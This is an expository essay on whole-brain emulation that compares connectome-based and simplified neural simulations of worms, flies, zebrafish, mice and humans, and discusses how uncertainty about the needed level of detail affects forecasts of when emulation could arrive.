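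A lifelike walk then shows very little about the wiring, because a network with enough adjustable numbers can learn to control a body even if its connections are wrong. Artificial networks that look nothing like a fly's brain can learn to control robots. To show that the connectome matters, the modellers would have to train a network with shuffled connections to control the same body and find that it moved less realistically. Shiu and colleagues made a similar comparison with shuffled connections for MN9. The modellers could also silence particular neurons after training and check whether real flies stumble in the same way when those neurons are silenced.

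For the same reason, a company's video of a virtual fly walking or grooming should count as evidence of an emulation only if the company also publishes such tests and lists which parts it took from the connectome and which it trained.

### Forecasting a zebrafish's brain activity

The larval zebrafish is small and transparent, so researchers can record from most of its brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about 80%, compared with about half of the neurons in the worm. They report that models using parts of the zebrafish's wiring can already predict how its brain holds the eyes steady, and that models with virtual bodies reproduce the way it turns to follow a moving background.

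ZAPBench (Lueckmann et al., 2025) is a public benchmark built from a similar recording, of more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish. It tests how well programs predict each neuron's future activity from its recent past. The first programs tested did better than simple baselines, such as assuming that activity stays the same, but left a lot of room for improvement.

A good score would not make a program an emulation, because the forecasting programs had no wiring diagram and could succeed by learning statistical patterns. The recordings are also too slow to show single spikes. A program might predict the recordings well and still be wrong about the effect of silencing a neuron.

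ZAPBench will become a better test of the argument about wiring, because researchers are now mapping the connections in the same fish's brain. Once the map is finished, modellers can check whether adding the real connections improves the forecasts more than adding shuffled ones, without combining one animal's wiring with another's activity.

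## What have large simulations of mammalian brains shown?

Nobody has mapped every connection in a mammal's brain, so modellers fill in most of the wiring from statistics, such as how often one type of cell connects to another. Some modellers build the same circuit with detailed neurons and with simple ones and compare the results, which gives direct evidence about how much detail an emulation needs. Others simulate as many neurons as a supercomputer can hold, which shows a lot about computers but much less about how detailed a model has to be.

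### One patch of visual cortex, built twice

Billeh and colleagues (2020), at the Allen Institute, built two models of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. One uses compartment models, and the other uses point neurons that are more flexible versions of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one model has a counterpart in the other with the same position, inputs and targets. The models cover a disc of cortex 845 micrometres in radius and contain 17 classes of cell. A separate module turns images into the signals that the thalamus would send.

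Even the detailed version models only its core in detail. Zanichelli and colleagues put the core at about 52,000 compartment neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons that give the cells near the core's edge their usual input.

Billeh and colleagues compared both versions with recordings from mice responding to visual patterns and found that the two produced similar distributions of firing rates. By Izhikevich's count, simulating a simple point neuron takes roughly a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for a neuron with a hundred compartments. The reduction for the whole network is smaller because both versions update the same number of synapses.

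This is good evidence that a network of point neurons can produce realistic firing rates. But the researchers tuned their networks to match the recordings, so it doesn't show that a modeller could swap the neurons in a finished model without changing anything else. A distribution of firing rates is also a coarse measure, because it would stay the same if every neuron exchanged its rate with another of the same type.

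An earlier model of a single layer of the same area, with 45,000 neurons, gave a more mixed result. After extreme simplification, it still did well on many measurements, but its quantitative agreement with experiments got worse. The rules relating neurons' connections to the images those neurons respond to mattered most for matching the experiments.

### Reducing the Blue Brain column to point neurons

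The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, spent years building a compartment model of a small column of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons of 55 shapes. Nolte and colleagues later used this model to study noise. When Markram and colleagues published it in 2015, they claimed that it reproduced a range of experiments without being tuned to do so. For example, raising the calcium concentration around the neurons switched the column from irregular firing to slow, synchronised bursts. Groups of three neurons also fired in precisely repeating sequences, as they do in living rats.

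If these properties emerged from the column's parts, a modeller can simplify the parts and see which properties remain. Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2016) did this in four steps in *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*.

1. They moved every synapse from the dendrites to the cell body. A signal from a distant synapse normally arrives late and weak, so they passed each synapse's current through a filter that imitates the journey.
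2. They ran the network in this form and recorded the total current and the voltage at each cell body.
3. They fitted a point neuron with 14 parameters to each cell's recordings.
4. They replaced all the detailed neurons with the fitted ones and repeated the tests that the Blue Brain team had run on the original.

The filter in the first step follows the equation

τ di/dt = −i + w × i_syn,

where i_syn is the synapse's original current and i is the current that reaches the cell body. The number w sets how much the filter weakens the signal, and τ sets how far it spreads the signal out in time. For the most distant synapses, the filter removed more than 90% of the signal and τ was as long as 35 milliseconds.

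The third step failed for 6,412 neurons, about a fifth of the total. Each of these received the parameters of a successfully fitted cell of the same type.

| Test | The column with point neurons, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Switch to synchronised bursts as calcium rises | Preserved |
| Activity between bursts | Doesn't fall close to zero, as it does in the original |
| Response to the movement of one whisker | Very similar in most cells, but some inhibitory cells fire much too fast |
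| Response to synchronised input from the thalamus | About 25% weaker at the centre, and spreads outwards much less |
| Precisely repeating sequences of three spikes | Present but much rarer |
| Distance over which correlations between groups of cells fade | 176 micrometres instead of 284 |

When Rössert and colleagues moved the synapses without the filter, the column needed more calcium to synchronise. With the filter, the match was almost exact. So the bursts depended on the delay and weakening of signals in the dendrites, which a modeller can imitate with two numbers per synapse.

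The other losses were harder to repair. Adding calcium made the repeating sequences common again by bringing the column closer to the point at which it synchronises, but the correlations between groups of cells mostly stayed too low. Rössert and colleagues say the low correlations might be a shortcoming of point neurons in general or only of their own method. Their method can't reproduce how inputs on one branch of a dendrite amplify each other, which was the main source of complexity in the neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues copied.

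They also fitted the point neurons at only one level of background activity, similar to that of a living brain. When they reduced the background input, the simplified column was too active. A brain's activity level changes greatly between waking and sleep, so a modeller would have to fit and test the neurons across the whole range.

Most of these differences are in degree, and whether they are acceptable depends on what the model is for. Someone studying synchronised bursts could accept them to save a lot of computation, but someone who needs signals to spread across the cortex as they do in the original could not. The comparison doesn't show whether point neurons would preserve long-term memory, because the original column had no long-term plasticity. The original also lacked gap junctions and glia.

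The detailed column is itself an approximation of rat cortex. Isbister and colleagues (2024) recreated five laboratory experiments in a larger Blue Brain model. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how that model's builders filled gaps in their data for young rats with measurements from mice, adult rats and other parts of the same region. A point-neuron model that perfectly matched such a reference model would reproduce any errors introduced by these substitutions.

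### Mouse and human brains at full scale

In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex at rest, which it made with the Allen Institute and others and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model tracks ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each neuron. A news item, *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, reports that one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate.

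Two other groups have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, using much simpler model neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes a model called the Digital Brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with about twice as many synapses, run on LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer.

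| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartment models | 145,728 computing nodes |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking | 18,432 computing nodes |

The Digital Brain ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. (The number of synapses that Lu and colleagues give per neuron implies a total of about 24 trillion, half the figure they report. They may count two types of receptor at each connection separately.)

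Forecasters can use these runs as a check on the hardware. Feng and colleagues report that their simulation sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical speed of the nodes it used. They estimate 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the mouse cortex run, less than 2% of the speed Carlsmith lists for Fugaku. Much of the difficulty lies in exchanging spikes. Messages in the LineShine run averaged 357 bytes, while network links approach their full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. A forecaster who compares a model's operation count with a computer's peak speed could therefore be wrong by a factor of 50 to 100.

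The mouse run also gives a rough measure of how much computation detailed neurons need in practice. If the 32 seconds and the 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s describe the same run, each simulated second took about 26 billion operations per neuron, including its synapses. With the same number of synapses per neuron, the five-compartment scenario of Zanichelli and colleagues would take about 0.23 billion. At 26 billion operations per neuron, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is closer to the roadmap's estimate for electrophysiology than to the review's. The comparison is rough because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, which should need fewer compartments than cortical neurons.

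### Why 86 billion neurons are not enough

Shuffling all the connections in one of these models would leave the computer with about as much arithmetic to do, as long as the firing rates stayed the same, because it would still have the same number of neurons to update and about as many spikes to deliver. Running the model therefore shows that the computer can do that much computation, but its builders have to compare the model with a real brain to show that it behaves like one.

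Lu and colleagues did make such a comparison. They scanned one co-author's brain and divided it into 23,863 small volumes (voxels). The scans determined how many neurons each voxel contained and how likely voxels were to be connected. The program then chose the individual connections at random. The model therefore resembles the co-author's brain at the scale of voxels, but it doesn't reproduce the connections between his individual neurons.

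They fitted the model to a functional MRI recording, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The simulated signals then had an average correlation of 0.93 with those recorded while the author was at rest. The fitting procedure kept adjusting the strengths of the synapses throughout the recording, so the correlation measures how closely an adjustable model can match the data it was fitted to.

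The recording is also very coarse, with one reading every 0.8 seconds for each voxel of the cortex, which contains about 830,000 neurons in the model. Lu and colleagues fitted a smaller version of their model, with 200 million neurons, and report that larger versions built from the same fitted values gave highly consistent signals. If a network 430 times smaller passes the same test, the test can't show that 86 billion neurons are necessary, let alone that point neurons are detailed enough.

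In a second, harder test, the author looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. The model has no eyes, so Lu and colleagues worked out from the scans what input its visual area must have received, and fed that in. The simulated signals in that area then matched the recorded ones with a correlation above 0.98, as expected given how the input was chosen, but the average correlation was 0.53 over the whole brain and 0.35 in the brainstem. They also trained a separate statistical program to predict his ratings from brain activity. When they gave it the model's activity, its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings, which accounts for about a third of the variation in those ratings.

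This is some evidence that the large-scale wiring carries signals to roughly the right places. It doesn't test the simulated neurons, because a population model with the same connections between voxels might do equally well. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out synaptic delays, many kinds of receptor and ion channel, and the changes in connections that come with learning. They simulated individual neurons because they regard the neuron as the basic unit of brain function, which is an assumption of the model, not a result.

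CerebroSim's way of saving memory shows how far a full-scale run can be from an emulation. It can regenerate synapses when they are needed instead of storing them, because an algorithm created the connections and running it again gives the same ones. A real person's connections come from genes, chance and a lifetime of learning, so an emulation would have to store them. At 16 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses take up 1.6 petabytes, more than the 1.2 petabytes of fast memory in the nodes that Feng and colleagues used. The nodes have plenty of slower memory, but reading from it would slow the simulation.

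The people who ran the mouse simulation made modest claims about it. Tadashi Yamazaki, of the University of Electro-Communications, told GEN, a biotechnology news site, that it was a technical feat but only a first step. Anton Arkhipov, of the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that simulations the size of a monkey's brain now seem technically feasible, but that making them biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building. Muir writes in the Allen Institute's article that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

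Ruohan Zhang, an AI researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, says that researchers modeling a particular person's brain should ask how much of that living brain they can observe and use to constrain the model. He thinks researchers should stop asking how many cells they can simulate.

### The dispute over IBM's cat brain

Neuroscientists had much the same argument in 2009, when Markram promised a simulation of a human brain within ten years. Later that year Dharmendra Modha, a researcher at IBM, announced the cat-scale simulation that Schulman criticised. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), it had 1.617 billion neurons and ran on 147,456 processors. Simulating one second of activity took about 643 seconds if the neurons fired once a second on average, and proportionally longer if they fired faster.

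Markram, who had once worked with IBM, wrote to the company's chief technology officer, calling the announcement a scam and the model "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation", and sent copies to reporters. He objected that Modha's neurons were far too simple. Each neuron in his own Blue Brain project had hundreds of compartments, with properties based on his laboratory's experiments.

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought the letter cast doubt on both projects. In a book excerpt published by Scientific American as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he writes that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and claim that the result resembles a brain. He agrees that Blue Brain's neurons were more faithful to real ones, but argues that Markram also had no well-defined standard for success, so nobody could tell whether the extra detail was bringing him closer to his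 goal.

Seung also criticized how Blue Brain wired its neurons together. Nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so the project assumed that neurons connect at random wherever their branches touch. Experiments had already found exceptions to this rule, and Seung expected more to be found. Making the simulated neurons more accurate would not correct errors in how they are connected.

He suggests that an adequate model of a person would consist of a connectome and a model of each type of neuron. There are far fewer types than neurons, so nearly all the information specific to one person would be in the connectome. By contrast, the worm's 302 neurons belong to about 100 types, and almost every type needs its own model. This might be another reason wiring diagrams have been less useful for the worm than for the fly.

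Seung's proposal would make the data problem much easier, because researchers could study each neuron type once and reuse the model in every emulation. It assumes that neurons of the same type behave alike, which he says is generally true of their electrical behaviour. Work on the fly's visual system supports this assumption, since Lappalainen and colleagues could give all the cells of a type the same parameters. Crab and lobster circuits give reason for caution, because the same identifiable neuron can differ severalfold between animals in its ion channels, with other differences compensating. Seung also accepts that the connectome could be insufficient if chemical signals outside synapses proved critical.

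### Knowing which behaviour to test

If removing a detail from a model doesn't change the behaviour being checked, this shows only that that behaviour doesn't depend on the detail. Rössert and colleagues could have concluded that point neurons were good enough if they had stopped after the synchronised bursts and the whisker test. They found the loss of correlation between groups of cells because the Blue Brain team had already measured that correlation in the original model. A property that nobody had thought to measure could have disappeared unnoticed.

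Seung's standard for a finished emulation is a version of the Turing test, in which people who know the original try to tell it apart from the simulation. He admits this is useless for judging early attempts, since they would all fail. A modeller needs intermediate tests to tell whether a change has brought the model closer to the original, and choosing those tests requires some idea of what the brain is doing.

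The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses this problem to argue against emulating a brain without understanding it, an approach in which researchers would measure how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, map the connections, and run the result. He supports mapping the human connectome, but he expects the first simulations to fail. He thinks their builders would have no idea what to fix because, without knowing what each part was supposed to do, they could not tell whether they had measured the wrong things or left out something important.

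One of his examples is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that makes a nursing mother release milk. Every few minutes during suckling, these cells fire together and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. A program that produces a pulse every few minutes is easy to write, but reproducing the pulses from the properties of the cells took researchers decades, even though they knew exactly what they were trying to explain and the cells were unusually easy to study. A model that succeeded, in 2008, had the neurons releasing chemicals from their dendrites, which in the standard account only receive signals.

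Another example is the aversion an animal develops to a new food when the animal feels sick a few hours after eating it. A 2015 study found two chemical changes in the cortex that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One lasts until about three hours after the taste, and the other until about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would get inconsistent results from these cells and might not find out why.

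Byrnes thinks a modeller who understands what a mechanism is for can avoid much of this trouble. For instance, a modeller who knew that a gene's activity served only to keep a taste in memory for a few hours could replace it with a simple timer. Without that knowledge, the modeller has to reproduce the chemistry and hope nothing is missing.

I find no good general answer to his point about choosing tests, but he probably overstates how helpless the builders would be.

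If researchers had recordings from a living brain, they could test the model's individual neurons as well as its behaviour. They could feed each simulated neuron the inputs that its biological counterpart received and see which neurons responded wrongly. This would locate faulty neurons without any theory of what the circuit does. It would not catch errors that arise only when neurons interact, and nobody can yet record every input to even one neuron in a living mammal.

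The fly research supports both sides. Shiu and colleagues could explain why their model failed to respond to the Phantom neurons without a theory of the whole brain, because the wiring diagram showed a chain of inhibitory cells leading to the motor neuron. But they already knew that the circuit controlled feeding and which motor neuron to watch, and nobody has comparable knowledge of most of the human cortex.

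### Simplifying a reference model step by step

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap suggests finding the right level of detail by experiment. Researchers would first build a model with more detail than they expect to need. Once it behaved correctly, they would simplify it a little at a time until its behaviour changed, then go back one step. They would not have to know in advance which details matter. The work of Rössert and colleagues is a small example of this method and shows that much of the process can run automatically.

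The method answers part of Byrnes's objection, because a modeller with a working reference model can trace each failure to the last thing removed. It doesn't help get the detailed reference model working in the first place. If that model fails, its builders face the problem Byrnes describes, with many more parameters to check.

Simplifications can also interact. Replacing dendrites with filters and using an average current for the ion channels might each be harmless alone but not together. With 20 details that a modeller can keep or remove, there are more than a million combinations to test. Removing details one at a time takes far fewer runs, but the order may affect which ones remain when the process stops.

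The reference must also be small enough to run. Rössert and colleagues could simulate their detailed column many times because it had only 31,346 neurons, but a column can't recognise a face or remember a conversation. A model that could do these things would have to cover much more of the brain, and nobody can yet run one that large at a generous level of detail. Researchers could use the method on a whole fly or larval zebrafish first. They would then have to test whether a simplification harmless in a fish is also harmless in a human cortex, where the neurons have much larger dendrites and memories have to last for decades.

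## Can a forecast be made while the level is unknown?

A forecaster who doesn't know how detailed a brain model has to be can still assign a probability to each level of detail, work out a date for each, and report the whole range. Choosing the probabilities is the hard part, and so far forecasters have taken them mainly from expert opinion.

### What the experts expected

In the Oxford workshop's informal poll, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6, while two favoured lower levels and two favoured higher ones. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people voted, but they thank 13 participants by name. If those 13 were the voters, the four dissenters made up almost a third of them.

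The group was not a random sample either, because the organisers invited experts in fields such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. People who spend two days planning how to emulate a brain probably find the idea more feasible than the average neuroscientist does, so they may favour coarser levels.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part, later said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that he expects an emulation to mix levels of detail. He thinks the timing of spikes will often be enough, as it was for an experimental implant that stands in for part of the hippocampus. Elsewhere, modellers may need more detail, such as the types of receptor at a synapse. He doubts that anyone will need to map every protein in the brain, but calls all this "strictly a hunch".

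If Koene is right, the finest level could still determine how much computing power an emulation needs, even if only a small part of the brain has to be simulated at that level. Suppose 99% of a brain needs only a spiking network and 1% needs a model with metabolites. Simulating the whole brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with the spiking network and 10²⁵ FLOP/s with the metabolite model. The 1% would therefore take 10²³ FLOP/s, about 100,000 times as much as the rest of the brain.

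### Drawing the level at random

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single choice of level with a range of possibilities. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Each run of his model goes through these steps:

1. Draw the required level of detail. The draws centre on detailed electrophysiology, following the workshop's consensus, with a spread of about one level.
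2. Convert the level into a computing speed, using the roadmap's figures.
3. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
4. Draw a future for the price of computing, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random selection of historical prices.
5. Find the year in which the budget buys the required speed.
6. Draw a year in the next three decades when serious work on scanning begins, and the time it then takes to succeed, typically about ten years.
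7. Draw the time that neuroscientists need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
8. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

For example, a run might draw electrophysiology as the level, a budget of $30 million, and a price curve on which that budget buys the hardware in 2058. If scanning succeeded in 2041 and neuroscience in 2049, the emulation would arrive in 2058, because the hardware would be the last requirement met.

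Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, then repeated the exercise with different historical prices, from the economist William Nordhaus, and with an exponential curve that never levels off.

| Assumption about computing | 25% arrive by | 50% arrive by | 75% arrive by | Hardware never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% of scenarios |
| S-shaped curve, Nordhaus's data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% of scenarios |
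| Exponential curve | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The dates cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. With Nordhaus's data, the median date is five years earlier, but fewer than half of the scenarios ever produce an emulation. Sandberg warns against reading the last column as a serious estimate of the chance of failure.

The exponential price curve delays the median by 51 years, even though all three versions use the same distribution of levels. This is surprising, since the S-shaped curve was supposed to be the pessimistic choice. The exponential curve gives a later date because it follows the slow long-run trend in prices, while the S-shaped curve can follow the faster progress after 2000 before it levels off.

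In the main version, hardware came last in 56% of successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With Nordhaus's data, neuroscience came last in 51% and hardware in 32%. Which one comes last affects how much warning people would get. If hardware is the limit, researchers should have working emulations of small animals for years before they can afford a human one. If neuroscience is the limit, the field might seem to make no progress for decades and then succeed suddenly, with enough hardware already available to run many copies.

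The level of detail had a less obvious effect. Early arrivals included both emulations that took little computing and emulations that took a lot, because a project could succeed early with a crude model or by being fast, well funded or lucky with computer prices. Later arrivals more often took a lot of computing.

One weakness of the model is that the time it allows for scanning and neuroscience does not depend on the level drawn in the first step. An emulation that includes metabolites needs many more measurements than a spiking network, so a finer level should delay the data as well as the hardware. The model therefore probably understates how much later emulation would arrive if it required a finer level.

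Sandberg says that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. But anyone can change one of the inputs and see how the predicted date changes, which isn't possible with a bare guess.

### Three levels and three dates

A smaller example shows how the level affects the date. Suppose we give a one-third chance each to a spiking network at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, electrophysiology at 10²² and metabolites at 10²⁵. At El Capitan's price, $1 million buys about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2026. If computing per dollar continues to grow tenfold every seven years, roughly the rate between Roadrunner and El Capitan, a model that needs C FLOP/s becomes affordable in the year

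2026 + 7 × log₁₀(C / (3 × 10¹⁵)).

For electrophysiology, C is about 3.3 million times what $1 million buys today. The logarithm is 6.5, so the wait is 46 years.

| Level | FLOP/s | Affordable for $1 million | Affordable for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2044 | Already |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2072 | 2051 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2093 | 2072 |

(With the corrected figure of 10¹⁹ for the spiking network, its dates would be 2051 and 2030.)

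On these assumptions, a project with $1 million has a one-third chance of affording the computing by 2044 and a two-thirds chance by 2072. The average date is about 2070, although no level becomes affordable that year. Reporting only the average would hide that the three possible dates span half a century.

The order of the calculation also matters. Averaging the three computing speeds first gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which $1 million buys in 2089. This is 19 years later than the average of the dates, because the highest speed accounts for nearly all of the average speed. To give each level its proper weight, a forecaster should work out a date for each level and then average the dates.

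### Ruling out a level

Now suppose that experiments change the probabilities. The table shows the effect on a project with $1 million.

| Evidence | Chance of affording it by 2050 | Chance by 2080 | Average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 67% | 2070 |
| A spiking network is not enough | 0% | 50% | 2082 |
| Metabolites are unnecessary | 50% | 100% | 2058 |
| A result four times as likely if a spiking network is not enough | 11% | 56% | 2078 |

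Ruling out the spiking network moves the average by only 12 years, but it eliminates the chance of an early date. Someone deciding whether to prepare for emulation before 2050 would care much more about that chance than about the average.

The last row is more realistic, because experiments rarely settle such questions completely. The three levels start with equal odds, 1 : 1 : 1. A result that is four times as likely if a spiking network is inadequate changes the odds to 1 : 4 : 4, so the probability that a spiking network is adequate falls to one in nine.

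Evidence that rules out electrophysiology will usually rule out a spiking network too, because if ion channels and voltages are not enough, a simpler model presumably isn't either. That would leave only the metabolome, which gives a date of 2093.

The weights also depend on the goal. The success of simple model neurons in the fly's feeding circuit should change a forecast of brief reactions much more than a forecast of preserved memories.

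### How far to trust the dates

The best argument for this method is still that it tolerates errors in the estimated cost, since a tenfold error moves the forecast date by only seven years on this trend.

But some errors in estimates of the required computing power are much larger than tenfold. The 2025 review's five-compartment estimate is about 700 times lower than the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology, and using it instead would move the middle date in our example from 2072 to 2052. A forecaster should therefore give each level a range of computing requirements as well as a probability.

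Errors in the price trend matter more the further ahead we look. If computing per dollar took ten years to grow tenfold instead of seven, $1 million would buy a spiking network in 2051 instead of 2044, but a model with metabolites in 2121 instead of 2093.

The trend might also end. If computing per dollar improved another thousandfold and then stopped, a million-dollar project could afford the spiking network but never the other two. A billion-dollar project would fall short of electrophysiology by a factor of about three. Closing that gap would take little more than three years if the exponential trend continued, but after a stop it would require more money or a more efficient model.

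Equal probabilities don't make the forecast neutral either, because the result depends on how we divide the possibilities. We counted chemistry as one level, but the roadmap has three: metabolites, proteins and the states of protein complexes. If we gave equal probabilities to these three, the spiking network and electrophysiology, the chance of needing chemistry would rise from one third to three fifths without any new evidence about the brain.

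A distribution centred on the experts' consensus can also give too little weight to the possibility that they missed something. If the draws in Sandberg's model follow a bell curve centred on level 5, with a standard deviation of one level, the chance of needing level 8 or finer is less than 1%. But two of the workshop's participants thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

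One remedy is to reserve some probability for requirements that nobody has listed. If we set aside 10% and give the three levels 30% each, the chance that $1 million will buy enough computing by 2093 falls from 100% to 90%. The chance still reaches 50% in 2072. The 10% is another judgement, and an unlisted requirement may need little computing, as slow chemical changes often would.

### The record of expert predictions

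If the probabilities come from experts, their record of predicting similar technologies matters. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, published since the 1950s. Experts' predictions commonly differed by 50 years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which was also the range in many predictions that had already failed.

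Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasters to have a poor record. People become good at predicting when they repeat a task and quickly find out whether they were right, but nobody had built a human-level AI, so the forecasters had no feedback of this kind. Many relied only on their impressions.

One of the paper's main conclusions, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. The argument about feedback does not depend on that comparison.

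It also seems to apply to emulation, since nobody has emulated a human brain. But Armstrong and Sotala classify emulation, unlike most AI predictions, as a plan, meaning a conditional claim that someone who carries out certain steps will succeed. Researchers can test parts of a plan along the way, for instance by trying to emulate a small animal first.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which takes mostly money and hard work, from insight, which takes a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take. Video games usually come out reasonably close to the planned date, even though making them takes a lot of creativity, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Armstrong and Sotala consider the 2008 roadmap one of the few forecasts that make a convincing case that grind can achieve the goal.

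This is plausible for scanning, which researchers can speed up by building more microscopes and automating the work. Finding the right level of detail is harder to classify. Simplifying a detailed model one step at a time would be grind, but researchers would first need a detailed model that worked. Sandberg himself doubts that anyone can estimate how long it will take to learn to interpret a scan. Researchers will discover which past projects the search for the right level resembles only when it is too late to help with a forecast.

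In a related criticism, Koene told MIRI that the roadmap focused almost entirely on scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address "system identification", which means working out what a component does from its input and output signals. Until researchers know how to do this for brain tissue in general, the plan lacks a step, and how long that step will take could be very hard to predict.

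A conditional plan also cannot be dated until someone funds it. Sandberg dealt with this by assuming that serious research would begin within 30 years, which is a guess about funding and politics as much as about neuroscience.

Armstrong and Sotala support his approach by pointing out that simple models often predict better than the experts who supplied the models' criteria. This is a reason to prefer a calculation with stated inputs to an expert's overall impression, but it does not make the inputs more accurate.

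### Data may take longer than computing

Affordable computing may be necessary for emulation, but it is far from sufficient, as the long effort to emulate the worm shows. A project that accepts a slower simulation can also start before it can afford real-time speed. On the seven-year trend, running a model at a hundredth of real time brings its date forward by 14 years.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. They estimate that researchers' capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. On the seven-year trend, computing per dollar grows about 27-fold per decade.

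Recording the activity of every neuron in a mammal is a long way off. According to Schons, researchers can now record about a million neurons 20 times a second, which is 20 million readings a second. Reading every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second in a mouse and 17.2 trillion in a human. If the number of readings per second grew fivefold each decade, it would reach the level needed for a mouse in about 41 years and for a human in about 85.

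Those waits are as uncertain as the ones for hardware. Schons says that researchers in the 1980s could record perhaps five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second. Growth from there to 20 million readings a second over 40 years is nearly twelvefold per decade, which would shorten the waits to about 26 and 55 years. But the trend may not continue into deep tissue, because microscopes can image only a region a few millimetres wide and electrodes damage the tissue they enter.

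For these reasons Schons expects researchers working on larger brains to infer activity from the structure and molecules of dead tissue. He calls this approach speculative. If it works, nobody will have to record the whole brain, and the recording trend will be a poor guide to when emulation will arrive.

The path to mapping the brain's wiring is clearer. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals such as the fruit fly cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are much larger, and checking a computer's tracing of one by hand costs about $1,000. Schons estimates that the total cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human to map a whole brain for $1 billion.

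PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, cuts this manual checking by a factor of about 80. If the whole saving carried over to the mouse, checking would cost about $12.50 per neuron. That is close to the target for a mouse but more than a thousand times too expensive for a human. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* similarly concludes that mouse connectomes are becoming feasible and that a human one is further off.

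The level of detail affects these costs too. Schons notes that accurate models might need labels for hundreds of different molecules instead of a few. The extra laboratory work could therefore delay emulation even if the molecular detail added little to the computing.

### Current estimates for mice and humans

Schons gives what he calls optimistic estimates of budgets and dates. The mouse and human figures are conditional on success with a smaller brain.

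| Brain | Cost | Date | Possible further delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's | About $100 million | Three to eight years from 2026 | Not given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | 10 years |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years |

He adds that costs could easily be ten times higher. With the further delay, his date for the human brain could fall between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. The budget also seems to require cheaper equipment, because he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices.

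These estimates are for a generic brain, which modellers would assemble from many people's data. Schons does not expect the first emulations to preserve anyone's memories or personality. An emulation of a particular person would come later and might need a finer level of detail.

Neuroscientists in general expect a longer wait. *What are memories made of?*, a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists, asked for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human.

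| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The figures are medians, and participants had to choose from a short list of years that had no options between 2095 and 2125. Even so, the typical participant gave human emulation only a 10% chance by 2075, which is more than two decades after Schons's optimistic date.

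It is hard to know whose forecasts to trust. People who work on emulation know the newest methods, but they may also have chosen the field because they were optimistic about it. Most neuroscientists have less reason to be optimistic, and perhaps less reason to follow progress in scanning. Neither group has had feedback on a forecast of this kind.

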